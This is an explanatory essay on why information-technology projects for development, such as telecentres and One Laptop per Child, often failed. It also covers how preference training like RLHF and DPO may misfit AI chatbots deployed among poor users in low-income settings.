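# Lessons from ICT for development failures for aligning AI deployed in low-income settings

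## What ICT for development is, and how AI models learn preferences

Information and communication technology for development (ICT4D) is the use of computers, phones and software to improve lives in poorer countries, and the research on that use. The field took its present form in the 1990s and has a long record of projects that disappointed their intended users. AI alignment, a younger field, aims to get AI systems to do what the people they serve want and would endorse, without harming them or others. The two fields now overlap because governments, charities and companies are putting AI systems into low-income settings, where most users are poor and money, skilled staff, electricity or connectivity is scarce, whatever the country's average income. Developers there must find out what people want from a machine. ICT4D projects often got this wrong, and AI companies mostly try to learn it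 with a statistical method based on other people's judgments.

### From telecentres to chatbots

*The ICT4D 2.0 Manifesto* (Heeks, 2009) starts its history in 1956, when the first digital computer in a developing country began doing numerical calculations at the Indian Institute of Statistics in Kolkata. For decades afterwards, the main users were governments, which wanted computers for their own administration, and then, in the 1980s, companies. According to Heeks, two changes in the 1990s turned attention to the poor themselves. The internet became generally available, and development agencies adopted concrete targets for poverty, health, education and gender equality, which became the Millennium Development Goals in 2000.

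Agencies had little time and needed something to show, so they copied the telecentre, a room or building with one or more internet-connected PCs, from rural Europe and North America. Telecentres were visible and quick to install, and they brought sales to the technology companies that were the donors' partners. They opened in countries from Colombia to Mali to India, and Heeks sums up the decade that followed as "failure, restriction, and anecdote". Many projects did not achieve their aims or did not survive, each reached few people, and much of the evidence in their favour was anecdotes from people with an interest in reporting success.

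Cheap laptops came next, most famously One Laptop per Child's XO. According to *Designing Culturally Aligned AI Systems For Social Good in Non-Western Contexts* (Varuvel Dennison, Jain and colleagues, 2026), pupils often left the laptops idle or played games on them because teachers had no training, nobody had adapted the curriculum, and schools lacked electricity and internet access. Meanwhile, mobile phones were spreading with little help from development projects. By 2009, fewer than one African village in 200 had an internet link through a PC, while mobile telephony reached more than two-thirds of the continent's people.

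As mobile phones spread, development projects began to use them. Uganda had more than 80 mobile-health applications in pilot in 2008. None reached national scale or shared data with another, and by 2012 the government had halted such pilots until it could set common standards. *Lessons from the frontier of AI in international development*, a page from Britain's Foreign, Commonwealth & Development Office (FCDO), reports these figures and relays a warning that AI could repeat this pattern.

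Chatbots are the current stage of ICT for development, and some already have many users. In the Indian state of Maharashtra, farmers can ask a chatbot named MahaVISTAAR questions in their own language, by voice or text. It searches sources such as research institutes and the national agriculture department, then returns a short answer with its sources. People downloaded it more than 3 million times in a few months, according to the World Bank's *Small AI Transforms Farming in India* (2026). PROMPTS, a text-message health service in Ghana, Kenya and Nigeria, reaches about 350,000 women and handles about 1.1 million messages a month. It has the most users of the eight deployments that Varuvel Dennison and colleagues studied; the smallest, an Indian veterinary chatbot, had fewer than 500. *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (Bouscaren, September 2026) describes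 a Kenyan chatbot that answers questions such as whether swelling is normal, for people with no search engine at hand.

The World Bank's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* reports 50 times as many ChatGPT visits per internet user in high-income countries as in low-income countries as of May 2025, and says that less than 10% of working-age people use AI in most of sub-Saharan Africa. Microsoft found that the gap in adoption between the Global North and the Global South widened from 9.8 to 10.6 percentage points during 2025. The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026) reported that the gap was still growing in 2026, although better handling of non-European languages was helping some countries, particularly in Asia, to catch up. Those 2026 estimates are based mainly on computers running Windows and on Microsoft's own products, so they probably don't count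 a woman who texts a health line from a basic phone. So general-purpose assistants are still rare among the poor, but single-purpose services that somebody else chose and set up for them can reach hundreds of thousands of people.

Three failures recur through this history. First, designers misjudge needs and build for wants, skills or conditions that the users do not have. Second, maintenance collapses, and a system that worked at launch stops because nobody nearby has the money, parts or training to keep it going. Third, projects create dependency, which means that a service stops or changes when an outside funder, host or supplier decides so. Researchers' explanations include Heeks's "design-reality gap" and the thesis that technology only amplifies capacity people already have. AI does not obviously avoid any of these failures. A chatbot may need no repairs in the village, but if it relies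 on a hosted model, which runs on its supplier's servers, a price change or a new version affects every clinic that uses it.

### How comparisons train a language model

A language model is first trained to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. At this stage it can continue a text but is poor at answering questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook (Lambert, 2025), gives the example of a raw version of Meta's Llama 3.1 prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with text about executive orders, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Developers next train the model on good answers to questions so that it learns the format. They then train it on preferences, and the classic method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

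*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes in detail InstructGPT, OpenAI's version of preference learning, which later work took as its template. The model writes several replies to one prompt, and a paid worker, called a labeler, ranks them from best to worst. OpenAI's team of about 40 contractors ranked four to nine replies at a time, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. These records of which answer a person judged better are called preference data.

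The developers then fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer, so that it reads a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the answer's score. The scores have to match the labelers' choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley-Terry formula. For two answers A and B with scores rA and rB,

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(rA - rB))).

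Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether swollen feet are normal. Answer A reassures her, while answer B tells her to have her blood pressure checked at a clinic. If the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the formula gives 1/(1 + exp(-1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 labelers in 100 will pick A. Equal scores would give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 would give about 95. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the labelers' actual choices, over many thousands of pairs, as probable as possible.

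Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, so the scores have no fixed zero point, and a high score does not mean that an answer is good. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the other answer the labeler saw, and a model can learn from pairs in which both answers are wrong.

In the last step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers also subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it has seen. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) show that the ideal result of this tuning is to multiply each answer's original probability by exp(r/β)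 and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the score and β is the strength of the penalty, so a larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the starting model.

If the starting model gave the two answers about swollen feet equally often, then with β at 1 the tuned model reassures the woman 73% of the time, just as the labelers would. With β at 0.1, the odds in favour of reassurance become exp(10) to 1, or about 22,000 to 1, so a divided majority among the labelers becomes near-unanimity in the output. If the 27 labelers in 100 who preferred the clinic visit were the midwives, their view would almost never appear, and the score would not have identified them as a group. Real labelers divide about this much. Those who worked on InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

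The method works when judged by labelers, who preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues also hired a second group of labelers, who had produced none of the training data, and this group favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. But both groups came from the same vendors. The result is good evidence that preference training fits a model to the preferences of its labelers and people like them, and much weaker evidence that the model would fit the preferences of, say, a farmer in Odisha.

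Direct preference optimization (DPO) achieves the same goal with fewer steps. Rafailov and colleagues showed how to rewrite the Bradley-Terry formula in terms of the language model's own probabilities. This lets developers train the model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025), a study of the datasets used for this training, describes DPO as the most widely adopted approach to preference-based alignment.

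Preference training is now one of several training stages. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. No program can check whether a reply suits a woman who lives a day's travel from a clinic, so questions like hers still require judgment, though not necessarily a person's. Collecting human comparisons well costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and Lambert notes that many newer teams use ready-made reward models or have another AI do the judging. A charity that builds a farm chatbot on an existing model will usually inherit preferences that others trained into it.

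### Whose preferences, and what they measure

Under the heading "Who are we aligning to?", Ouyang and colleagues name the people whose preferences shaped InstructGPT. They list the labelers, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia; themselves, since they wrote the labeling instructions and settled the hard cases; and OpenAI's customers, whose prompts supplied much of the training material. The customers' own users influenced the model only indirectly. Ouyang and colleagues observe that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which is not necessarily what those people want. The labelers could not see where an answer would be used.

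The people who give the feedback, the people who pay and the people who use the system can be three different groups. In a rich country these groups overlap, because many users of AI assistants pay for them and some of their neighbours do labeling work. In low-income settings they may not overlap at all. All eight services in the study by Varuvel Dennison and colleagues were free to their users and run by non-profit institutions, as the researchers' selection rules required. Free service helps poor users, but it removes a source of information about what they value. Heeks (2008), in *ICT4D 2.0*, reports a suggestion that developers look at where the poor have already "voted with their wallets", which at the time meant mobile phones far more than telecentres. Spending can't show what users think of a chatbot that a ministry or a foundation pays for. Users can stop texting the chatbot if it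 is bad, but that does not stop its funding.

"Preference" can also mean at least two things, and both differ from benefit. A stated preference is what a person says she wants. A choice is what she does when the options are in front of her, and it usually takes some of her money or time. Benefit is what happens afterwards to her health, income or learning. The woman with swollen feet might tell a visiting researcher that she values detailed medical advice, and then, given both answers, pick the one that reassures her and saves her the journey. Swelling is common in pregnancy, but it can also be a sign of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition with high blood pressure. If she has it, she would benefit from the answer she did not pick.

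Each kind of evidence has its own weakness. People who take part in design exercises often give the answers they think the designers want to hear, as Heeks warned in 2008, and those who speak up may be a small local elite. Choices are harder to fake, but people change them once something depends on them. Lenders in Kenya use machine learning to decide from people's phone behaviour who qualifies for a small loan. In a field study there, people learned the rules of such algorithms and changed how they used their smartphones (Bjorkegren and Blumenstock, 2023, in *Technology for Development*). Choices also depend on what is on offer. The World Bank, which backs digital farming tools in India, takes MahaVISTAAR's 3 million downloads as proof that farmers and frontline staff are eager for fast, reliable advice. They may well be, but a download is a choice that takes little effort, and finding out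 whether farmers benefited would require measuring their harvests.

A labeler clicks on behalf of a stranger, pays nothing for the choice and never lives with the result. In those respects, the click is closer to an opinion about what somebody else ought to like, even though it looks like a choice.

Asking the people affected is slower, but it can reveal things that no labeler abroad would think of. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the government of Togo used satellite images and mobile-phone records to identify the poorest residents for cash payments. The project interviewed tens of thousands of beneficiaries to align the system with local definitions of poverty. Bjorkegren and Blumenstock report that many people interviewed in rural Togo were concerned about what their neighbours would find out, while few worried that the government or a company might see their data.

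## Theories of why development technology fails

Heeks blames failure on a mismatch between a system and the place that receives it, which implies that a designer who learns enough about a clinic can build something that works there. Kentaro Toyama, who co-founded Microsoft Research India, blames it on limits in what local people and institutions were already able and willing to do. On his account, a clinic without staff or commitment will get little out of even an excellent system, including one that uses AI.

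### The gap between design and reality

Heeks, Mundy and Salazar (1999), in *Why Health Care Information Systems Succeed or Fail*, call a system a total failure if nobody ever puts it to use or if its users abandon it immediately. In a partial failure, the system runs but misses major goals or has serious unwanted effects. They call it a sustainability failure when a system works for a year or so and then stops, and a replication failure when it works at the pilot site but nowhere else. They say that every health computing conference is full of systems that will fail to replicate.

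In this theory, technology fails because of the gap between what its design assumes and the actual conditions where it is used. Heeks and colleagues compare the two on seven dimensions: information (what people need to know and how it reaches them), technology (equipment, power and connections), processes (how the work gets done), objectives and values, staffing and skills, management and structures (who owns the system and who answers to whom), and other resources (money and time).

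One success was ComputerLink, which connected 26 AIDS patients at home with one another and with an online encyclopaedia. It used basic PCs, needed one nurse occasionally, and supported the patients' existing habits of looking for information and talking to people in the same position. Each patient used it about 300 times in six months. It ran all night, and patients logged in as often between 10pm and 3am as between 10am and 3pm. By contrast, a British hospital abandoned its pilot of an expert system for coloscopy, an examination of the bowel. The system produced statistics that hardly anyone wanted, needed more powerful computers than the hospital had, and automated decisions that the medical staff thought people should make.

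Some gap between a system's design and its surroundings is necessary, however, because people introduce systems to change something, and a system that matched its surroundings exactly would leave them as they were. Heeks and colleagues therefore describe a trade-off in which a more ambitious design may bring larger benefits but is more likely to fail.

### Scoring a project

*Most eGovernment-for-Development Projects Fail* (Heeks, 2003) later turned the model into a step-by-step guide for finding and reducing risks. Assessors score the gap on each of the seven dimensions from 0 (none) to 10 (largest) and add up the scores. A total of 0–14 means the project may well succeed. At 15–28 it might be a partial failure, at 29–42 it might fail totally or may well fail partially, at 43–56 it may well fail, and at 57–70 it almost certainly will, unless somebody closes the gaps.

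The following example is invented. A charity sets up a chatbot that answers pregnant women's questions and sends urgent cases to a rural clinic.

| Dimension | What the design assumes | What the place is like | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Women describe their symptoms in written English | Most send voice messages in a local language | 6 |
| Technology | Every woman has her own phone | Many households share one, though the signal is good | 3 |
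| Processes | A nurse expects each woman whom the chatbot sends | The clinic gets no notice, and patients queue from dawn | 8 |
| Objectives and values | Everyone wants fewer needless visits | The clinic's budget depends on its number of visits | 5 |
| Staffing and skills | A nurse checks doubtful answers within the hour | One nurse sees 60 patients a day | 7 |
| Management and structures | The district health office runs the service | The charity's staff in the capital hold the passwords | 6 |
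| Other resources | The district pays for messages after two years | The district has no money for them | 7 |

The total is 42, so the project might fail totally or may well fail partially. One more point on any row would move it into the next band, and nobody could rate a gap precisely enough to defend a 7 over an 8. The individual rows are more useful than the sum. A perfect model that understood every language and worked on any phone, even a borrowed one, would close the first two gaps and lower the total to 33, which is still in the same band. If the charity instead kept the same AI but paid for a second nurse and gave each woman a referral slip, the processes gap might fall to 3 and the staffing gap to 2, which would lower the total to 32.

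Adding the scores also hides gaps that are fatal on their own. A chatbot for a district with no phone signal would score 10 on technology, but if everything else fitted perfectly, its total would also be 10, which is still in the band for likely success.

*Minding the Design Reality Gap* (Ayoung and Abbott, 2021) covers eight government telecentres in the Upper East region of Ghana. Thirty users, 8 district officials, 11 managers and the researchers themselves scored the gap between the centres' design and reality. The four groups' total scores ranged from 42.5 to 47.2, with an average of 44.8. The gap was largest for money and time, at 7.2, followed by management at 6.8, while technology scored 6.3. The planners had expected people to come for crop prices, weather and government information, but most came to email friends or have something printed. The centres closed at 5pm, just when pupils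 and workers were free to use them.

The four groups' agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because five of the eight centres had already closed and people who know that a project has failed will naturally find gaps in it. Managers also pointed the researchers to frequent users, so the scores left out people who had never found a reason to come. The method also allows for only one design. Users in Ghana had their own idea of what the centres should have been, and Ayoung and Abbott found no place for it in the scoring.

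A better test would score projects before anyone knows how they end. Lessa, Negash and Belachew came closer in *Steering e-Government Projects from Failure to Success*, assessing a land-records system while an Ethiopian city was still introducing it. But they deliberately chose a project that was already a partial failure, so their study can't show that high scores predict trouble. For now, the scoring is most useful as a checklist to help designers look beyond the technology.

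### Where large gaps come from, and how people close them

In *Failure, Success and Improvisation of Information Systems Projects in Developing Countries*, Heeks identifies three situations where large gaps are especially likely. "Hard-soft" gaps appear when a design assumes that people in an organisation follow its formal rules, but they do not. "Private-public" gaps appear when a government body adopts a system built for companies, and "country context" gaps appear when a system built for one country is used in another.

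An intensive care unit in North America had a hard-soft gap. The law required nurses to assess each patient and record the assessment within the first 90 minutes of a shift. Nurses who arrived to find a critically ill patient treated that patient first and did the writing later, which they could do unnoticed with paper records. The new computer system stamped every entry with the time, and the record could be used in court. According to Heeks and colleagues, some nurses coped by not using the system.

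The other two problems, designing for the private sector and designing for another country, both arose when British hospitals imported nursing systems from the American private sector. The makers had designed these systems to assign the cost of care to individual patients, and fewer than 30% of the hospitals got them fully working. A foreign-funded health information system in the Philippines failed after its designers assumed skilled programmers, sound infrastructure and demand for the kind of reports an American health organisation uses. A clinic chatbot can easily have all three problems, since it may assume that the clinic works as its manual describes, and it often relies on a model that a foreign company tuned for its own customers.

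Heeks's remedy is local improvisation, in which people on the spot alter the system, their own routines or both until the two fit. Heeks and colleagues recommend asking staff what they actually do, rather than what they are officially supposed to do, and showing them rough prototypes early. They also suggest keeping some dimensions fixed so that a project changes only a few things at once. But somebody local must have the power to make the changes. One user in Ghana suggested a wireless connection so that people with laptops could work outside the crowded room, but the managers had no plans to provide one. Staff at a clinic that uses a chatbot can change their own referral procedure and perhaps rewrite the chatbot's instructions, but they cannot retrain a hosted model that was trained on the preferences of labelers abroad.

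Designers could also avoid some gaps by finding out more beforehand. Nyansiro, Mtebe and Kissaka (2021), in *E-Government Information Systems (IS) Project Failure in Developing Countries*, drew 18 causes of failure from 64 publications, then traced them to 181 root causes. Poor work on requirements (what a system must do) had the most root causes, with 22. At the Uganda Management Institute, for example, an analyst left vital finance features out of the specification for a student information system, and the system failed. The ranking counts how many different reasons researchers have named for each problem, not how often each problem makes a project fail, so it is weak evidence that asking better questions would prevent most failures.

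### What the failure rates rest on

The most quoted figures, also from Heeks, are that 35% of projects fail totally, 50% fail partially and 15% succeed. These are estimates from survey data, published in 2003, and cover only e-government projects. They exclude telecentres, school laptops and farm services run by charities. In *The Origins of Failure*, Masiero (2016) relied on the same figures and noted the lack of newer ones, although the use of phones and the internet had grown enormously since 2003. Heeks himself considers another figure, that up to 80% of public-sector computer projects fail, to be a guess.

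The 85% figure combines total and partial failures, but partial failure is a broad category. The Ghanaian telecentres missed most of their goals, but schools held computer lessons in some of them. Whether such a centre failed depends on which goals the assessor counts, and official plans for these projects tend to be ambitious. The Ghanaian plan, for example, included a radio station for every centre, but nobody had built one.

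The failure rates also lack a comparison with rich countries. The British hospitals did about as badly with their nursing systems as poor countries supposedly do with e-government. One reply to Toyama, Boston Review's *Affirmative action engineering*, points out that many more projects fail than succeed in Silicon Valley too. So the record supports the loose claim that failure is common, but not an estimate of the odds for a particular chatbot, or of how much of the risk comes from poverty and how much from computer projects in general.

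### A system that people used and that still failed

Masiero found that a project in the Indian state of Kerala failed even though its designers understood the problem, they finished the system on time and the public adopted it.

India's Public Distribution System sells rice, wheat, sugar and kerosene to poor households at subsidised prices. A household needs a ration card to buy them, and a new card whenever it moves, gains or loses a member, or runs out of pages for the shopkeeper to stamp. In August 2010 about 600,000 applications were stuck in Kerala, because a single office in the state capital handled them all. The next month the state launched the Ration Card Management System, which let people apply online, usually at a government telecentre.

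Between November 2011 and September 2012, Masiero conducted 126 interviews with officials, designers, cardholders and others. The system was doing well by the usual measures. It had almost entirely replaced the paper forms, and telecentres listed ration cards among their most popular services. Applicants no longer stood in long queues, and they left with a receipt with an expected delivery date. But they often waited well past that date, because every application still went to the same office, which had too few staff and no training in the new software. Masiero calls this an expectation failure, a term from earlier research for a system that does not achieve what its stakeholders expect.

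To find out why, Masiero considered seven possible causes: informational, technological, financial, organisational, cultural, historical and institutional. Ignorance was unlikely to be the cause, because the designers worked closely with the department that ran the office. The software was simple, less advanced states already had it, and the government could afford it. The remaining explanation was political. The state's citizens have a long history of activism and expect to deal with their government directly. An election was due in 2011, and voters would notice a new way to apply but not a faster back office.

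The evidence about motive is circumstantial, and no official surveys measured how the system had performed. Heeks's model can also cover the case, since Masiero herself classes it as a gap in objectives and values, and Heeks counts a system that misses its main goal as a partial failure. She objects that naming the gap doesn't explain why designers who knew where the bottleneck was left it alone. If the cause was political, more research on users would not have helped.

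An AI chatbot, like the online application form, is the part of a service that people see. Preference data consist of judgments about replies, so they cover only that part. In the invented clinic, women might rate the chatbot highly and follow its advice to have their blood pressure checked, then queue from dawn and go home without seeing the nurse.

### Technology as an amplifier

Toyama argues that the effects of technology depend on the people who use it. LIRNEasia's *Can telecenters and OLPC end poverty* (2010) quotes him as saying that technology, however good the design, is "only a magnifier of human intent and capacity" and "not a substitute". He says that when a village gets a PC, the main users are young men who play games and watch films. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011), Toyama attributes this amplification to differences in people's access to the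 technology, their capacity to use it and their motivation to use it for a given purpose.

Amplification widens inequality even when everyone's income grows by the same proportion. In a hypothetical example, a farmer with little land, credit or schooling earns $200 a season, and a better-equipped neighbour earns $1,000. An advice service that raises each income by half brings them to $300 and $1,500, so the gap grows from $800 to $1,200. It grows further if the neighbour also gets the service first and has the money to act on its advice. A service that substituted for missing knowledge might instead add $300 to the poorer farmer's income and nothing to that of the neighbour, who already knew what it taught.

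The same reasoning applies to institutions. If a health office does not intend to serve remote villages, technology will not make it do so, and technology can strengthen bad intentions as easily as good ones. The Ethiopian land system made records quicker to find, but officials still sometimes bypassed it for personal gain.

Applied to AI, the thesis implies that people who already have more schooling, money or skill will gain most, even if everyone has equal access. It also implies that well-run institutions will improve, while those that lack staff or motivation won't change much. Toyama applied the thesis to farming in the summary of a talk for ICTforAg (2023), a conference on technology in agriculture. He predicted that AI would make well-resourced farming more efficient but would have "little direct impact" on poor smallholders, because a lack of money, physical conditions and a limited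 ability to absorb new methods hold them back. His prediction assumes that the world economy continues largely as it is.

The telecentres in Ghana match this account rather well. Ayoung and Abbott conclude that they were fit for purpose and failed largely because the district assemblies that owned them lacked commitment, and the assemblies lacked money from the central government. Some managers waited eight or nine months for their pay. Only the centre whose manager was on the assembly's payroll was fully operational.

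*Affirmative action engineering* argues against Toyama that the successes matter more than the failure rate, as they do for investors in start-ups. That is a fair point about a whole portfolio of projects, but it doesn't help a district that has paid for one of the failures. Another response to Toyama, Boston Review's *Need patience*, credits technological progress with helping to cut absolute poverty in developing countries from 29% in 1990 to 18% in 2004. But this claim covers technology of every kind, and if technology amplifies existing capacity, as Toyama argues, it would also produce growth wherever institutions were strong enough to use it.

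A more serious problem is that the thesis can explain almost any result. Toyama can attribute a project's success to existing capacity and its failure to a lack of capacity. The thesis can be tested only if somebody measures capacity before the technology arrives.

### Whether AI is different

The best argument that AI will avoid these failures is that it shrinks several of the gaps Heeks describes, namely those in information, technology, skills and money. Telecentre users had to travel, type, read and know what to search for. A chatbot can take a spoken question in the user's own language, on a phone the household already has. It can also tailor its answer to the person asking, which a leaflet or web page cannot do, and each extra answer costs little.

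AI also directly challenges Toyama's amplification thesis, which treats capacity as something that people bring to the machine. A pregnant woman with swollen feet and a bad headache needs a blood-pressure check, but she could learn this from a village PC only if she knew how to look it up. A chatbot can tell her, so it supplies some of the expertise that the thesis assumes is missing. Toyama acknowledges that humanity has never before faced "a rival in intellect", but still expects little direct benefit for smallholders.

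Some of these advantages are older than AI. The mobile-health pilots that Uganda halted also used phones and could send messages cheaply. AI adds conversation and tailored answers, which help most when people lack information. A chatbot may get a woman to the clinic in time if she did not know that her symptoms were dangerous, but it can do little for her if she already knew and could not pay for the journey. Most settings have both problems, so a chatbot's value depends on how much of the harm comes from each. Researchers disagree about how new AI is in this respect. On a World Bank panel in 2025, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton spoke about AI as a "normal technology", while Dan Björkegren of Columbia used evidence from teachers in Sierra Leone to ask whether it could "leapfrog the web".

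Field trials can help settle whether AI differs from older technology, but a large average gain is not enough, because it is also consistent with amplification if strong users account for most of it. AI would look different if people who started with the least schooling, money or skill gained at least as much as the strongest, in health, income or learning and not just in messages sent. Stronger evidence would be an understaffed clinic that improved without extra nurses and kept the improvement after the project team left. Toyama's view would gain support if the benefits went mainly to people who were already doing well, or appeared only where a committed institution acted on the AI's advice. Trials in which researchers provide the phones, the training and a nurse on call are hard to interpret, because the researchers have supplied much of the capacity themselves.

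Weak results in a local language would also fit either theory. Heeks would attribute them to a gap in information and expect users to benefit once the model handled their language properly. Toyama would expect the stronger users to stay ahead even then. Repeating the trial with a better model, in the same places and with the same staff, would help show which of them is right.

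## Misjudged needs: trials and case histories of laptops and mobile money

Nobody can say how the Ghanaian districts would have done without their telecentres, because no researcher followed similar districts that never had one. One Laptop per Child (OLPC), a non-profit that grew out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), sold laptops for schools to governments around the world. The evidence on these laptops is better because a lottery in Peru decided which of several hundred rural schools would get them, and researchers followed the pupils for ten years. M-Pesa, a Kenyan service for sending money by mobile phone, is a famous success from the same period, and the people who built it described how they found out what customers wanted.

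### What the laptop's designers assumed

Nicholas Negroponte, a co-founder of the MIT Media Lab, unveiled the laptop at a United Nations summit in Tunis in November 2005. It was supposed to cost $100, charge with a hand crank and reach hundreds of millions of children by the end of 2007. The crank broke off when Kofi Annan, then UN secretary-general, turned it. According to *Laptops alone can't bridge the digital divide* (Ames, 2021), the finished machine, the XO, came with an ordinary power adapter, cost about $200 and sold just under 3 million units.

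The designers expected children to teach themselves. OLPC wanted every child aged 6 to 12 to own a laptop, and said that children did not need to be able to read or write to use one because the laptop would help them learn. Negroponte credited the idea to Seymour Papert, an MIT researcher who believed that children learn best by building things with computers. *Interview with Morgan G. Ames on 'The Charisma Machine'* (Jenkins, 2019) describes the child they had in mind as the "technically precocious boy". CITRIS's *Morgan Ames on the Life, Death, and Legacy* quotes Ames, who wrote a book about the project, as saying that the designers worked from nostalgic memories of their own childhoods.

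Negroponte and Papert expected much less of teachers than of children. Negroponte said that the laptops would replace teachers who "might only have a sixth-grade education". GOOD's *Go Ahead, Give a Kid a Laptop and Walk Away* reported his claim that half the children using the laptop in Peru were teaching their parents to read and write. Papert thought an eight-year-old could do 90% of the technical support and a twelve-year-old all of it. OLPC set up no repair network and shipped 1% extra laptops as spares.

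Negroponte also saw little need to test any of this. On his blog, The Jester (2010), Toyama described a debate in which Negroponte likened the laptops to vaccines and implied that a project was not worth the trouble if it needed an experiment to prove its value.

### What reached the Peruvian schools

Peru became OLPC's largest customer, with about 900,000 laptops. At $200, each cost almost half of Peru's annual spending per primary pupil. Oscar Becerra, who ran the programme at the education ministry, explained his reasons in *Oscar Becerra on OLPC Peru's Long-Term Impact*. When the government tested 180,000 teachers in 2007, 62% could not read at the level expected of a pupil finishing primary school, and 92% fell short in maths. Becerra expected better teaching to take 10 to 15 years and wanted to give children something in the meantime. He started with remote schools where one teacher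 taught all six grades, because these usually come last and often get nothing.

The laptops held 39 programs and about 200 e-books, but no software tied to the maths or language curriculum, and hardly any of the schools had internet access. OLPC's first principle was ownership, and children were allowed to take the laptops home, but the government would not replace one that was stolen or badly damaged. Some principals therefore kept the laptops at school, and some parents preferred this because they thought they would have to pay for any damage. Only about 40% of pupils had taken theirs home in the week before researchers asked.

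The first randomized evaluation, *Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012), compared 209 schools that had received laptops with 110 that had not, after about 15 months. The children did use the laptops. In the laptop schools, 82% of pupils had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26% in the others. The average effect on maths and language scores was 0.003 standard deviations, which is practically zero. The margin of error rules out a gain of more than 0.11 standard deviations, which would move an average pupil past about 4 more classmates in 100. Attendance, homework and motivation did not improve either. Few homes had more than five books, but the 200 e-books on the laptops did not change how much the children read.

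How pupils used the laptops helps explain this. In the laptops' records, word processing, browsing, calculating and other standard functions made up 45% of the programs that pupils opened, games 18% and music 14%. The programming tools, which mattered most to Papert, made up 5%.

The one encouraging result came from three tests of general cognitive skills (abstract reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed). Pupils with laptops scored an average of 0.11 standard deviations higher, equal to about five months' normal progress. This evidence is weak, because a difference that large would turn up by chance about 7 times in 100 if the laptops had no effect.

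### Ten years of exam records

Fifteen months may be too short for teachers to learn how to use a new tool. Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues (2025), in *Laptops in the Long Run*, therefore used government exam and enrolment records up to 2019 to follow a different set of 531 rural schools, 296 of which had won laptops in the lottery. They found no significant effect on academic performance, primary or secondary school completion, or university enrolment, but some evidence that pupils in the laptop schools moved up through the grades more slowly.

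An earlier version, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), rules out gains larger than 0.05 standard deviations in maths and 0.03 in reading on second-grade exams between 2009 and 2016. Each year, 86.9% of pupils in the comparison schools moved up a grade, about one percentage point more than in the laptop schools.

The two versions differ on whether laptops delayed children's schooling. In October 2024 the abstract on the Inter-American Development Bank's website, also headed *Laptops in the Long-Run* (2024), reported "negative and significant effects" on finishing primary and secondary school on time. The full text put these at 2.2 and 3.1 percentage points but urged caution, because researchers who test many outcomes will find some large differences by chance. After a correction for this, neither effect was significant. A policy brief that followed, *Do Children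 Benefit from Personal Laptops in the Long Run?* (Beuermann, Cristia and colleagues, 2025), listed the delays among its results without that warning. The abstract of the published article mentions only the slower grade progression, not a delay in finishing school. In a later summary, *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026), the estimate for finishing primary school on time is 2.1 points, too imprecise to rule out no effect. The estimate hardly changed, but the researchers became more careful in interpreting it. Even the slower grade progression is only borderline significant after such a correction, according to VoxDev's *One Laptop per Child* (2025). It is therefore safer to conclude that the laptops brought no academic benefit than that they did harm.

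In 2013 the researchers also surveyed 140 of the schools. Teachers in the laptop schools were much more likely to have had training (63% against 28%), but they were no better with computers. They reported using computers in class for only 0.8 hours a week more than teachers in the comparison schools, who reported 3.7 hours. Pupils became clearly better at operating the XO, by 0.4 standard deviations, but their internet skills and overall cognitive skills were no better.

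The government began sending laptops to the comparison schools in 2011, and by 2019 those schools had 0.4 per pupil. The later results therefore compare schools that had a laptop for every child with schools where children shared a smaller number. But Cueto and colleagues got the same results for the early years, when the difference in laptop numbers was larger.

More time does help with some technologies. Cueto and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Lakdawala, Nakasone and Kho, who found that test scores in Peruvian schools that got internet access rose by 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations after one year and by 0.06 to 0.11 after five.

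### What Ames saw in Paraguay

The trials show that Peruvian teachers made little use of the laptops but do little to explain why. Ames spent seven months with an OLPC project in Paraguay and went back in 2013. The project had 10,000 laptops and, in 2010, an excellent reputation among OLPC's supporters. Paraguay Educa, the charity in charge, had done much that Peru had not. It installed power sockets and Wi-Fi in the schools, hired a trainer for each school and sent a repair team round every week.

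Lessons with the laptops still went badly. Ames describes batteries that ran out halfway through a class, pupils who had forgotten to charge their machines or had deleted the program the teacher wanted, and internet connections that stalled when a whole class went online. Most teachers soon gave up. Ames told Jenkins that after about a year, 15% of the laptops did not work and at least as many others had missing keys or damaged screens. Children could not fix these faults. Someone on the project estimated that by 2013, after money had run short, at most 40% of the laptops were usable.

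Outside school, two-thirds of the children had no interest in the laptops, and the others mostly wanted them for music, videos and games. In *The Media Machine*, Ames notes that the children themselves regarded this as "learning". OLPC had misjudged the children's needs and tastes. But watching the children would not by itself have produced a better school programme, because an AI system trained on which programs they chose to open would have learned to offer more games.

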